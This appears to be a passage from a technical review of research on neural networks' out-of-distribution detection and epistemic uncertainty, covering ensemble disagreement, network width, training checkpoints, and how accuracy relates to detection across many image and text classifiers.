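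### Wide networks as averages

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that larger networks disagree less because a wide network already behaves like the average of many smaller ones, and averaging reduces disagreement. Suppose that 70% of all trained networks would give an OOD input a probability of 1 and the rest would give it 0. The standard deviation across single networks is then 0.46. Across averages of four networks it is 0.23, and across averages of 100 it is 0.05. The individual networks still differ as much as before, but comparing only the averages hides most of those differences.

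Mutual information divides in the same way, into disagreement between groups and disagreement within them. If four members output 1, 0, 1 and 0, their mutual information is 1 bit. Pairing each 1 with a 0 makes both pairs average 0.5, so disagreement between the pairs is zero and the full 1 bit comes from disagreement within them.

Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. When he averaged their predictions in groups of up to 12, the groups disagreed much less about images of house numbers than the individual networks did. OOD detection also got slightly worse as the groups grew. He did not retrain any of the networks, so differences in training cannot explain the drop in uncertainty. Ensembles of random forests showed the same effect.

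The claim that a single wide network contains such an ensemble is harder to test. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST at seven widths and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, as OOD data. The table shows five of the widths.

| Units in the two hidden layers | Accuracy | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 32 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
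| 256 and 128 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| 512 and 256 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 4,096 and 2,048 | 98.6% | 0.010 | 0.114 | 0.848 |
| 8,192 and 4,096 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The second and fourth rows have the same accuracy, but the wider networks are 41% less uncertain about clothing. This is the clearest evidence in these sweeps that size affects OOD uncertainty even when accuracy stays the same. Uncertainty about digits fell by an even larger proportion, so the ratio of clothing uncertainty to digit uncertainty rose from about 8 to 11. AUROC also rose slightly, so the wider networks separate digits from clothing at least as well.

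Kirsch looked for the hidden ensemble by searching a single wide network for ten smaller networks, each using a different selection of the wide network's weights. Together they recovered most of the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble. However, the search favored selections that differed from one another, so the search itself may have caused some of the disagreement. The extracted ensemble was also worse at detecting clothing than the wide network. Kirsch accepts that the experiment doesn't prove the hypothesis.

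In the width experiment, the difference between clothing and digits in the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction fell from 0.48 to 0.28 as the MNIST networks became wider. Averaging finished predictions cannot explain this drop, because regrouping an ensemble's members leaves their overall average, and therefore its entropy, unchanged. Averaging inside the network, before softmax, might explain it. Logit gaps of 5 and −3 average to 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, whereas the average of their separate probabilities is 0.52.

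Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which different random initializations lead to the same predictor, but only if the networks' initial outputs are zero. Otherwise the trained predictor still depends on the random starting function, and even infinitely wide networks can disagree away from their training data.

### Graph networks

Graph neural networks, which process data such as road maps and molecules, use averaging explicitly. Each layer updates a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets and found that the members barely disagreed on any dataset. In classification, an ensemble typically raised the likelihood of the correct labels by less than 1% compared with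 a single network, whereas studies of image classifiers report gains of about 20%. Ensembles of ten networks did no better than ensembles of five.

The ensemble members did not disagree much more on unfamiliar data. When Vieira and colleagues tested networks on more densely connected parts of a graph than they had trained on, the share of variation explained in one dataset fell from 60% to 36%. The ensemble's gain in likelihood remained below 3%.

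They explain the agreement, at least for predictions about individual nodes, with a bound. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum of squared differences between neighbouring nodes. If every member fits the training labels exactly, the variance between members, added up over all nodes, is at most

(ρ − E) / λ,

where ρ is the members' average energy (or any upper limit on it), E is the least energy that any fit to the labels requires, and λ measures how well the unlabelled nodes are connected to the labelled ones. Because combining neighbours makes predictions smooth, ρ tends to be small. Consider a chain of nodes with a label at each end and ρ − E = 0.01. With three unlabelled nodes between the ends, λ is 0.59 and the total variance cannot exceed 0.017. With 99 unlabelled nodes, λ is only 0.001 and the limit rises to about 10, so members have room to disagree in the middle of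 the chain.

The members computed nearly the same function with different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged those weights, the resulting network usually performed worse than a single member.

When predicting traffic speeds, a Bayesian version of the same kind of network expressed more uncertainty than the ensemble, with about the same typical error in speed. Its average loss was 1.32, compared with 2.39 for the ensemble. The ensemble did worse than giving every road the same average speed and spread, which had a loss of 1.37.

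The study supports the idea that averaging suppresses disagreement. In an illustration on a chain of 100 nodes, graph networks of different depths all fitted the labels perfectly, but members of the deeper ensemble, which smooths more, barely disagreed. The illustration compares depths, so it gives no direct evidence about the effect of width.

### Other size trends, and a different definition

Larger networks do not always give less uncertainty. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi et al., 2025) compared image networks with 11.7 to 60.2 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Epistemic uncertainty rose with size under IVON, a training method that learns a distribution over the weights, which meets the size requirement. It showed no clear trend with Monte Carlo dropout, and it fell slowly with dropout in vision transformers, by less than 13% for each doubling of the number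 of parameters.

More data usually lowered epistemic uncertainty on both ordinary and corrupted photographs. However, it raised epistemic uncertainty when dropout was combined with a training method that favours weights for which the loss changes little when they are slightly altered. Rosso and colleagues call their comparison of network sizes using IVON and dropout preliminary. Their charts of uncertainty against size don't show accuracy, so differences in training quality could have contributed to the trends.

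Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, question whether disagreement measures the whole of epistemic uncertainty. They define it, for a calibrated language model, as all of the loss that a perfect model would avoid. For an ensemble, this divides into two parts:

average member's loss − perfect model's loss = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − perfect model's loss).

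The first bracket is zero when the members agree, so their disagreement shows this part of the uncertainty. The second contains errors that all the members share, such as those due to limited size, which disagreement cannot show. If the members' average loss is 3.0, the ensemble's loss is 2.9 and a perfect model's is 2.5, disagreement shows only a fifth of the uncertainty (0.1 of 0.5).

Under this definition, a larger network should have less epistemic uncertainty because it can come closer to the truth. That contradicts the size requirement, which is based only on how many ways a network of a given design can fit the data. If the disagreement is about what "epistemic uncertainty" means, falling uncertainty in larger networks is a paradox only under the definition behind the size requirement.

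Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts in several families of language models. In a family trained on web text, a model ten times larger had 31% less disagreement and about 44% less avoidable loss. Predictions improved as disagreement fell, but disagreement fell more slowly than avoidable loss, so it accounted for a growing share of the remaining uncertainty. That share is uncertain because nobody knows a perfect model's loss exactly, but the fall in disagreement does not depend on that figure. On specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, disagreement was higher but still fell with size.

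Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing during training increased their disagreement at every model size, but it also made the individual models worse, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble. In this case, most of the extra uncertainty came from worse networks.

### What a size trend can hide

Three of these sweeps (Kirsch; Fellaji and Pennerath; Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) include accuracy or loss at each size, and in all three, uncertainty sometimes fell while performance held steady or improved. Accuracy doesn't capture calibration, so a stricter comparison would match the networks on held-out loss and choose the learning rate separately for each size.

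Without such a comparison, the effect of network size can be mistaken for an effect of training. In Kirsch's table, the smallest networks are the most uncertain about clothing and also the least accurate. Someone who looked only for a correlation would conclude that uncertain networks tend to be worse, but the smallest networks still classify 98% of digits correctly.

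## Following one network through training

Researchers can separate the effect of training from that of network size by saving copies of a single network as it trains (checkpoints) and testing OOD detection on each one. The copies share the same architecture and data and differ only in the amount of training. Several studies have found that stopping somewhat early makes OOD inputs easier to tell from familiar ones. That should not happen if a less trained network gives moderate estimates on OOD inputs merely because it has learned less.

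### A better detector at epoch 60

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, trained DenseNet-101, a 101-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They measured the false positive rate, which is the share of OOD images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. Their main score was the energy,

E = −ln Σ exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over the logits of all classes and a low energy counts as familiar. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, so energy uses information about the size of the logits that confidence discards.

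The false positive rate was lower around epoch 60 than at the end of training, even though test loss and accuracy kept improving after that point. An intermediate checkpoint also did better than the last one with other OOD images, four learning-rate schedules, a second architecture, and CIFAR-100 as the training data. After epoch 60, the network became more confident about both familiar and OOD images, and their scores overlapped more. The earlier checkpoint thus gave more moderate estimates on OOD images and separated them better from familiar ones.

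Detection scores fluctuate, so some intermediate checkpoint will often beat the last one by chance. *GROOD* (2023) reports that the AUROC of five detection methods on CIFAR-100 had standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.011 over the last 15 epochs. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and no trend, the best of 15 independent checkpoints would be about 0.017 above the average. Chance is less likely to explain a decline that lasts dozens of epochs and appears in so many settings.

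*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) trained three networks for each of several lengths fixed in advance, from 50 to 500 epochs, so it didn't have to pick checkpoints. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising with longer training, but AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers seemed to drop beyond 200 epochs. AUROC also varied much more than accuracy between networks trained for the same length.

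### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

The CIFAR-10 network's OOD detection began to decline while its performance on new CIFAR-10 images was still improving, so it was not overfitted in the usual sense. Early stopping based on held-out loss or accuracy would therefore let training continue past the best point for OOD detection.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting. With DenseNet-101, early stopping based on accuracy lowered the false positive rate only from 38.3% to 37.8%. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased accuracy from 93.7% to 94.3%, but also the false positive rate, to 47.4%.

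They conclude that such remedies help little, but their results for a 40-layer network, WRN-40-4, are less clear-cut. A weight decay of 0.01 lowered the false positive rate from 58.5% to 50.2% and reduced accuracy by less than one point. A dropout rate of 0.4 lowered the false positive rate to 51.1% and slightly improved accuracy. The problem may therefore be more closely related to overfitting than they suggest, even though the overfitting isn't visible in the test loss.

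### The role of atypical examples

Networks tend to learn typical examples first. Many of the training photographs that DenseNet-101 still misclassified at epoch 60 looked unusual for their class. Zhu and colleagues propose that memorising these photographs makes a network worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. For instance, a network that has learned to confidently label a blurred, half-hidden shape as a dog may do the same with a blurred picture of something else.

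To test this, they took the network from epoch 60 and fine-tuned one copy only on training images with a high loss (atypical) and another only on those with a low loss (typical). Each set had 200 CIFAR-10 images. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 3.5% of the atypical images correctly and all of the typical ones. The table shows the false positive rates after fine-tuning.

| Training data and network | Images in each set | After atypical images | After typical images |
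|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 200 | 62.1% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-4 | 200 | 66.4% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 1,000 | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-40-4 | 1,000 | 86.9% | 80.0% |

They made 12 such comparisons with sets of different sizes. The atypical images led to a higher false positive rate every time, by between 0.5 and 14.5 points.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred images seems to do some damage even when the images are typical: it left DenseNet-101 with a rate of 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with 43% for the fully trained network in the main experiment. Atypical images also have large losses, which produce large changes to the weights. Some of the extra damage may come from the size of those changes rather than from anything specific to atypical images.

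### Features that familiar and unfamiliar images share

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, saw a similar rise and fall with an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC first rose as test error fell, then declined while test error continued to fall. Late in training, AUROC also fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint. They attribute the decline to features common to many image collections, which a large network learns as it memorises its training data.

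A simple model shows how such features can improve classification and harm detection. Familiar inputs belong to class +1 or −1. One special feature has an average value of +1 or −1, matching the class, on familiar inputs and 0 on OOD inputs. Another d features are only weakly informative, with averages of +η or −η, and they behave in the same way on both kinds of input. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier computes

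f = x₁ + η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1}),

predicts the class from the sign of f, and treats a large |f| as familiar.

Let k = 1 + dη². Measured in standard deviations, the average output is √k away from zero for familiar inputs and (k − 1)/√k away for OOD inputs. Adding shared features increases √k, so accuracy always improves. But the difference between the two distances is 1/√k, which shrinks. With η = 0.01, the model gives these results:

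| Shared features (d) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 0.67 |
| 30,000 | 97.7% | 0.64 |
| 100,000 | 99.95% | 0.58 |

AUROC rises at first because fewer familiar inputs end up near zero by chance. It then falls because the shared features dominate the output, making familiar and OOD inputs look increasingly alike. The model involves no training, so it explains the decline only if later training adds shared features.

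Cheng and colleagues found some support for this by removing about 90% of a network's weights, which weakened the decline. Combining this with averaging the weights of successive checkpoints raised the AUROC of a large network's confidence from 0.912 to 0.940. Accuracy also rose, from 95.7% to 96.0%, so better detection doesn't always require lower accuracy.

### What the gain costs

Zhu and colleagues designed their method, Unleashing Mask, to return a finished network to something like its earlier state. They temporarily switch off a small random share of the weights, which makes the network misclassify atypical images again, and record its average training loss, t. They then fine-tune the complete network to minimise |L − t| + t, where L is its training loss. Whenever L falls below t, training raises it again. The target t was 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 1.20 on CIFAR-100. The table gives the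 results for DenseNet-101 with energy as the score.

| Training data | Network | Accuracy | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fully trained | 94.0% | 0.921 | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | After Unleashing Mask | 92.8% | 0.937 | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fully trained | 74.9% | 0.763 | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | After Unleashing Mask | 64.6% | 0.762 | 74.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the false positive rate fell by more than nine points, while accuracy fell by 1.2 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by ten points, but the false positive rate fell by only about four and AUROC did not change, a trade-off few users would accept. The gain was also smaller when ordinary confidence was used as the score. After 20 epochs of the same fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate fell from 60.1% to 53.6% and AUROC rose only from 0.899 to 0.903, while accuracy fell to 91.7%.

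A variant of the method avoids the loss of accuracy by learning which weights to switch off for detection and keeping the full network for classification. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 94.0% and the false positive rate fell to 30.7%. Users could try something similar by keeping two checkpoints, an earlier one for detection and the last one for classification, if they have the computing resources to run both.

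The benefit depends on how unfamiliar the images are. For the CIFAR-10 network, Unleashing Mask lowered the false positive rate on pictures of textures from 57.1% to 41.6%, but made no difference on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. For the CIFAR-100 network, it raised the rate on CIFAR-10 photographs from 82.2% to 89.6%. A network may need the features it learns late in training to distinguish closely related classes.

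### The same question in text

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, fine-tuned three pretrained language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) to classify texts by sentiment, topic or type of question. They tested checkpoints after 1,000 to 20,000 training steps and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The models had converged after 3,000 steps, and validation loss did not rise even after 20,000.

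Longer fine-tuning still made OOD detection worse, and the false positive rate worsened more than AUROC. The only exception was RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples, adjusted for their spread.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that the effect depends on the kind of unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics and tested it on sentences from a logical-inference dataset. In one version of the experiment, AUROC fell from 0.955 after one epoch to 0.919 after ten. Without fine-tuning it was 1.00, although the model classified only 5% of the posts correctly, about the same as guessing.

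The results reversed when the familiar and unfamiliar texts were news items from the same source on different topics. AUROC rose from 0.55 before fine-tuning to 0.88 after. Uppaal and colleagues explain that a pretrained model groups texts by domain, so newsgroup posts and inference sentences are already far apart. Fine-tuning divides the familiar texts into clusters by class, and texts from other domains often land between the clusters. This makes them harder to detect, but it also helps separate topics within one domain.

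*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) offers a compatible explanation. As fine-tuning continued, test accuracy tended to rise, but AUROC fell, and so did the model's ability to represent general properties of a sentence, such as its length.

The unadapted RoBERTa had learned a great deal about language, so it is not a typical poorly trained network. The detection method also compared the network's features without using class probabilities.

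### Generative models and newer evidence

Generative models learn the distribution of the training images and need no class labels. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) trained one such model, GLOW, for 250 epochs on each of several image collections. They scored a new image by how much one more training step on it would change the weights in each layer.

Partly trained models mostly did as well as fully trained ones or slightly better. The gains were larger for a model trained on house numbers, whose AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.977 after ten epochs and 0.924 after full training.

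There were also clear exceptions, such as a model trained on small ImageNet photographs, whose AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.895 after 40 epochs to 0.999 after full training. The early checkpoint reported also varies by dataset, from epoch 1 to epoch 150, so the comparison doesn't show how well a user would do by choosing a stopping point in advance.

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) found the opposite trend in a diffusion model, another kind of generative model. As training progressed, the model's likelihood estimates became better at identifying scientific predictions with large errors, then levelled off. Detecting errors is a different task from detecting OOD inputs, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model peaks before training ends.

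### Between networks and within one network

Detection can worsen as a network's accuracy improves during training, although earlier evidence suggests that better classifiers are better OOD detectors. Zhu and colleagues argue that these findings are compatible because the earlier evidence compares different networks and theirs compares stages of the same network. In their experiments, DenseNet-101 was only 0.15 points more accurate than WRN-40-4 but had a much lower false positive rate (42.7% against 58.5%). The accuracy gap is so small that this pair adds little to the evidence about different networks. Both networks detected OOD images better after Unleashing Mask had reduced their accuracy.

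Three invented networks show how both patterns can hold at once.

| Network | Accuracy at epoch 60 | AUROC at epoch 60 | Accuracy at epoch 100 | AUROC at epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 0.82 | 86% | 0.80 |
| B | 89% | 0.87 | 91% | 0.85 |
| C | 94% | 0.92 | 96% | 0.90 |

At either epoch, the more accurate networks have higher AUROC, but within each network, AUROC falls by 0.02 as accuracy rises by two points. This could happen if C's architecture extracts better features, which help with both tasks, while the last 40 epochs mainly fit unusual examples, which helps only with classification. Someone who saw only the finished networks would rightly choose C, but could not tell that C was a better detector at epoch 60. Even among finished networks, higher accuracy does not always come with better detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found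 that detection first improves with accuracy and then declines across 56 versions of one architecture.

Grefsrud and colleagues also compared finished networks in their grid search on synthetic data. Some of these networks may have separated OOD points better earlier in training, but this is uncertain because the evidence for such a stage comes from images and text.

These results limit the claim that moderate estimates are a by-product of poor training. A CIFAR-10 network with 92.8% accuracy is not poorly trained just because further training would bring it to 94.0%. It gives more moderate estimates on OOD images and separates those images better from in-distribution ones, which is a real gain for a small loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-100 network that lost ten points of accuracy was poorly trained, and its AUROC did not improve.

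Moderate predictions do not help detection when a network has barely learned its task. Rubruck and colleagues found that predictions are nearly constant early in training, so they cannot separate familiar inputs from OOD ones. Detection also suffers when training settings prevent a network from learning well. When Zhu and colleagues trained DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10 with a dropout rate of 0.5, its accuracy was 75.3% and it classified 68.2% of OOD images as familiar, compared with 38.3% for the ordinary network.

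## Comparing many finished networks: accuracy and OOD detection

In the checkpoint studies, OOD detection could get worse as a network's accuracy rose, but earlier comparisons of finished networks had found that the more accurate networks were also better at detecting OOD inputs. If that were a general rule, any setting that harms classification should also make familiar and OOD inputs harder to separate, however moderate the network's estimates become. In more recent comparisons, which control for more of the other differences between networks, the rule holds over only part of the range.

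### Evidence that good classifiers are good detectors

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, studied how well networks detect images of classes that were missing from their training data. In a typical test, a network learns six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then has to tell photographs of those six from photographs of the other four. The researchers trained a small convolutional network in three ways on several datasets and compared its accuracy on the known classes with its AUROC at detecting the missing ones. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.95, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear trend.

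They then tested ready-made networks of many designs that classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The OOD images came from another 1,000 classes, either similar to the known ones (hard) or very different (easy). The correlation between accuracy and OOD detection was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among ResNets (a family of convolutional networks) of different sizes, it was at least 0.99 for both.

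Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. Since the true class probabilities minimise the expected cross-entropy loss, a network with a lower test error should also be better calibrated. Its confidence should then be low on inputs it is likely to get wrong, which they take to include images of unknown classes. This last step doesn't follow, because calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes.

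Their other evidence is stronger because they raised accuracy deliberately, by training the small network for longer, varying its training images more and using label smoothing. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the AUROC of its confidence reached 0.827, while earlier work reported 0.577 for the same basic method. Some of these changes affect confidence directly, so the gain may not come from accuracy itself.

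Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, compared 525 ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they ranked thousands of unknown classes by the average confidence it gave them, and used the ranking to build tests at 11 levels of difficulty. Every classifier misclassified more than half of the images of viceroy butterflies, one of the hardest unknown classes, as monarchs, a similar species from the known classes.

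The Spearman correlation between accuracy and average AUROC, which compares rankings instead of exact values, was 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, it was 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the difficulty. Some weakening is normal in such a subgroup, because other differences affect the ranking more when accuracies are close. In this subgroup, the best predictor of OOD detection was how well a classifier's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

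### What else differs between the networks

The correlation of 0.95 pools results from different datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and known digits are easy to tell from unknown ones. TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. For the basic method, earlier work reported an AUROC of 0.978 on digits, compared with the 0.577 on TinyImageNet. Differences in difficulty between datasets would therefore produce a strong correlation even if, within each dataset, the more accurate networks were no better at detection.

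The ImageNet comparisons use a single training task but vary the architecture, which can make overall correlations misleading. Across all the classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, the correlation between number of parameters and AUROC was 0.45. Within architecture families, it was 0.94 for Swin transformers and 0.79 for ResNets, but −0.85 for Res2Net and −0.94 for Twins. Some families have few members, so their correlations are unreliable, but the trends clearly run in opposite directions in different families, which the overall correlation doesn't show.

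Accuracy can mislead in the same way. A newer architecture often comes with more parameters, longer training and additional data, and each may affect classification and detection separately. The vision transformer in the study by Vaze and colleagues had been pretrained on some of the supposedly unknown classes.

The near-perfect correlation among ResNets avoids most of these problems, but the networks still differ in size. The correlation therefore doesn't show that improving one ResNet's accuracy with a new training recipe will also make it better at detecting OOD inputs.

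### One architecture, 56 ways of training

Krumpl and colleagues tested this by comparing 56 networks with the same architecture (ResNet-50, which has 50 layers) and the same training data (ImageNet). Only the training method differed. Some networks learned from distorted or blended images, some first learned general features by comparing images with one another, and some used recent recipes that combine many techniques. Nobody had tuned any of them for OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detectors, which are rules for computing a familiarity score from a finished network, to eight OOD datasets. The datasets ranged from photographs of objects similar to the known classes to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

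The original ResNet-50 recipe gives an accuracy of 76.19%. Among networks up to that accuracy, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Among those above it, the correlation was −0.082, and across all 56 networks it was 0.04.

The correlation of −0.082 probably understates the decline. It appears to pool thousands of results, one for each combination of network, detector and dataset, so the large variation between detectors and datasets hides the differences between networks. The paper lists each network's average AUROC over all detectors and datasets. The mean of these averages is 0.865 for the 17 networks with accuracies between the original recipe's and 79%, and 0.820 for the nine networks above 79%.

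Most of the networks with low accuracy come from adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly to mislead the network and then teaches it to classify the altered image correctly. Other researchers had trained one series of ten such networks, increasing the permitted size of the alteration from 0 to 5. Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and average AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.745. Small alterations did little harm. At a size of 0.5, accuracy was still 73.2% and average AUROC was 0.875.

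These networks completed their training, but on a harder task that conflicts with accuracy on ordinary images. Those with large alterations are still poorly trained if judged by their results, since their accuracy is far below what the data allow. Krumpl and colleagues add that adversarial training narrows the gaps between logits, which makes probabilities more moderate. Moderate estimates, low accuracy and poor detection therefore occur together here because of the choice of task rather than undertraining.

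Low accuracy doesn't always reduce OOD detection this much. One network learned from images with altered textures, which forced it to recognise objects by shape. It had an accuracy of only 60.2% but an average AUROC of 0.847. The most accurate network in the study, at 80.9%, had an AUROC of 0.743.

### An accurate network that is too moderate

The most accurate network used a recipe called TorchVision 2, which includes two ways of combining training images. MixUp blends two images and their labels, so an even blend of a dog and a cat is labelled "half dog, half cat". CutMix pastes part of one image into another and divides the label in proportion to the areas. The table compares networks that used only MixUp or only CutMix with the original and TorchVision 2 networks. The last two columns give the false positive rates of two detectors on OOD photographs of plants. One detector uses the largest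 logit as its score, and the other, ReAct, limits unusually large feature values before computing the energy.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Calibration error | False positive rate, largest logit | False positive rate, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 3.6% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 20.4% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 41.3% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

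Accuracy rises from row to row while detection gets much worse. The calibration errors show that the TorchVision 2 network is often too moderate even on familiar images. It is right 80.9% of the time, so overconfidence can contribute at most 19.1 points to its calibration error, and at least 22 of the 41 points come from confidence that is too low. Training on blended labels encourages this because it rewards the network for dividing its probability between classes.

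If "poorly trained" includes being poorly calibrated, the best classifier in the study counts as poorly trained. Temperature scaling could correct much of its miscalibration, but it would not improve OOD detection based on the largest logit.

Krumpl and colleagues traced the decline to the last hidden layer. The feature vectors became shorter and less varied from the original recipe through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2, and the largest logits of familiar and OOD images overlapped more. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller features, so a recipe that shrinks the features of familiar images leaves a smaller difference to detect.

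RegMixup, a variant that trains on ordinary images alongside the blended ones, did less damage, with an accuracy of 76.7%, a calibration error of 2.9% and an average AUROC of 0.881. Good calibration does not guarantee good OOD detection either. Another recent recipe had 80.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 3.0%, but its average AUROC was 0.835. Across all 56 networks, the correlation between calibration error and AUROC was −0.17, and most of that came from the adversarially trained networks.

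### Detectors that suit some networks and not others

Krumpl and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%, the network for 10% and the detector for 7%. Another 21% came from the interaction between network and detector, which is large when a detector works well on some networks and badly on others. With 56 networks and 21 detectors, chance would produce some apparent interaction, but the unexplained variation implies that chance accounts for only about 2.5 of those 21 percentage points.

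ReAct, for example, was developed for conventionally trained networks, in which OOD images tend to produce irregular feature values, and it fails when a new training recipe changes that pattern. GRAM, which compares relationships between features in several layers with those seen in training, is much less sensitive to the training recipe. Its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the original one.

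A low AUROC can therefore mean that the detector doesn't suit the network. The network's features may still contain the information that distinguishes OOD images, even if its confidence or largest logit no longer shows it.

### How classification errors lower AUROC

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, offer an explanation for much of the link between accuracy and detection. They trained 396 image classifiers, most of them on data with some wrong labels, and tested 20 detectors. Many detectors, especially confidence, separated OOD images from familiar images that the network had classified correctly, but not from those it had misclassified. A less accurate network misclassifies more familiar images, so its overall AUROC is lower.

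The effect arises because AUROC compares a random familiar image with a random OOD one. If a is the network's accuracy, the familiar image is a correctly classified one with probability a. Therefore

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong),

where the two values on the right compare OOD images with only the correctly classified or only the misclassified familiar images.

For confidence, Krumpl and colleagues found averages of 0.9072 for correctly classified images and 0.6770 for misclassified ones. At 76% accuracy, the formula gives

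0.76 × 0.9072 + 0.24 × 0.6770 = 0.852.

At 60% accuracy, it gives 0.815. AUROC falls by almost 0.04 although detection hasn't changed for either group of images. The table compares this with two other detectors. KNN scores an image by its distance from the nearest training images in the last hidden layer.

| Detector | AUROC, correct | AUROC, wrong | Overall at 76% accuracy | Overall at 60% accuracy |
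|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.852 | 0.815 |
| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM's overall score doesn't depend on accuracy in this calculation because it treats both groups alike. The calculation is only an illustration, since it uses values for the two groups averaged over all 56 networks, and real networks differ in these values as well as in accuracy.

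The effect can be larger. In the experiments of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, confidence had a median AUROC of about 0.5 for misclassified images, no better than guessing. If 0.5 replaces 0.677 in the formula, the same loss of accuracy lowers AUROC from 0.809 to 0.744.

However, it explains only a small part of the decline under adversarial training. Averaged over all detectors, the gap between the two groups of images was about 0.10. A fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 56.2% should therefore lower AUROC by about 0.02, but AUROC fell by 0.145. Krumpl and colleagues found that within each group, detection rose and then fell with accuracy, so these networks really are worse at separating familiar images from OOD ones.

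Whether the mixing effect matters to users depends on what they want from a warning. If they want to find only unfamiliar objects, misclassified familiar images cause false alarms. But a user about to act on a classification may want a warning about any image the network is likely to get wrong. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also question whether detectors should let misclassified images pass.

### Equal accuracy, different detection

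Networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they detect OOD inputs. In *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay (2020) trained a small convolutional network with seven optimisers, the algorithms that use the slopes of the loss to update the weights. On pictures of clothing, the seven networks had accuracies between 95.6% and 97.1%. When the OOD images were random noise, the Mahalanobis distance was a much better detector than confidence in the network trained with SGD, but confidence was better in the one trained with Adamax.

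The optimiser's effect on OOD detection depends on the detector. For networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on clothing, confidence averaged an AUROC of 0.978 over the seven optimisers, with a standard deviation of 0.005, while the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.691, with a standard deviation of 0.044. The small differences in AUROC for confidence could well be chance, because five networks trained with the same optimiser from different starting weights ranged from 0.964 to 0.982. Abdelzad and colleagues used default learning rates, so their comparison of optimisers is partly a comparison of learning rates.

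Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested how wrong training labels affect OOD detection. They took labels from human annotators, which often differed from the official labels, and made two artificial sets with the same share of errors. In one set, the errors followed the annotators' typical confusions between classes, and in the other they were spread evenly over all images and classes. The three kinds of error led to similar accuracy, but most detectors did worst with the evenly spread errors.

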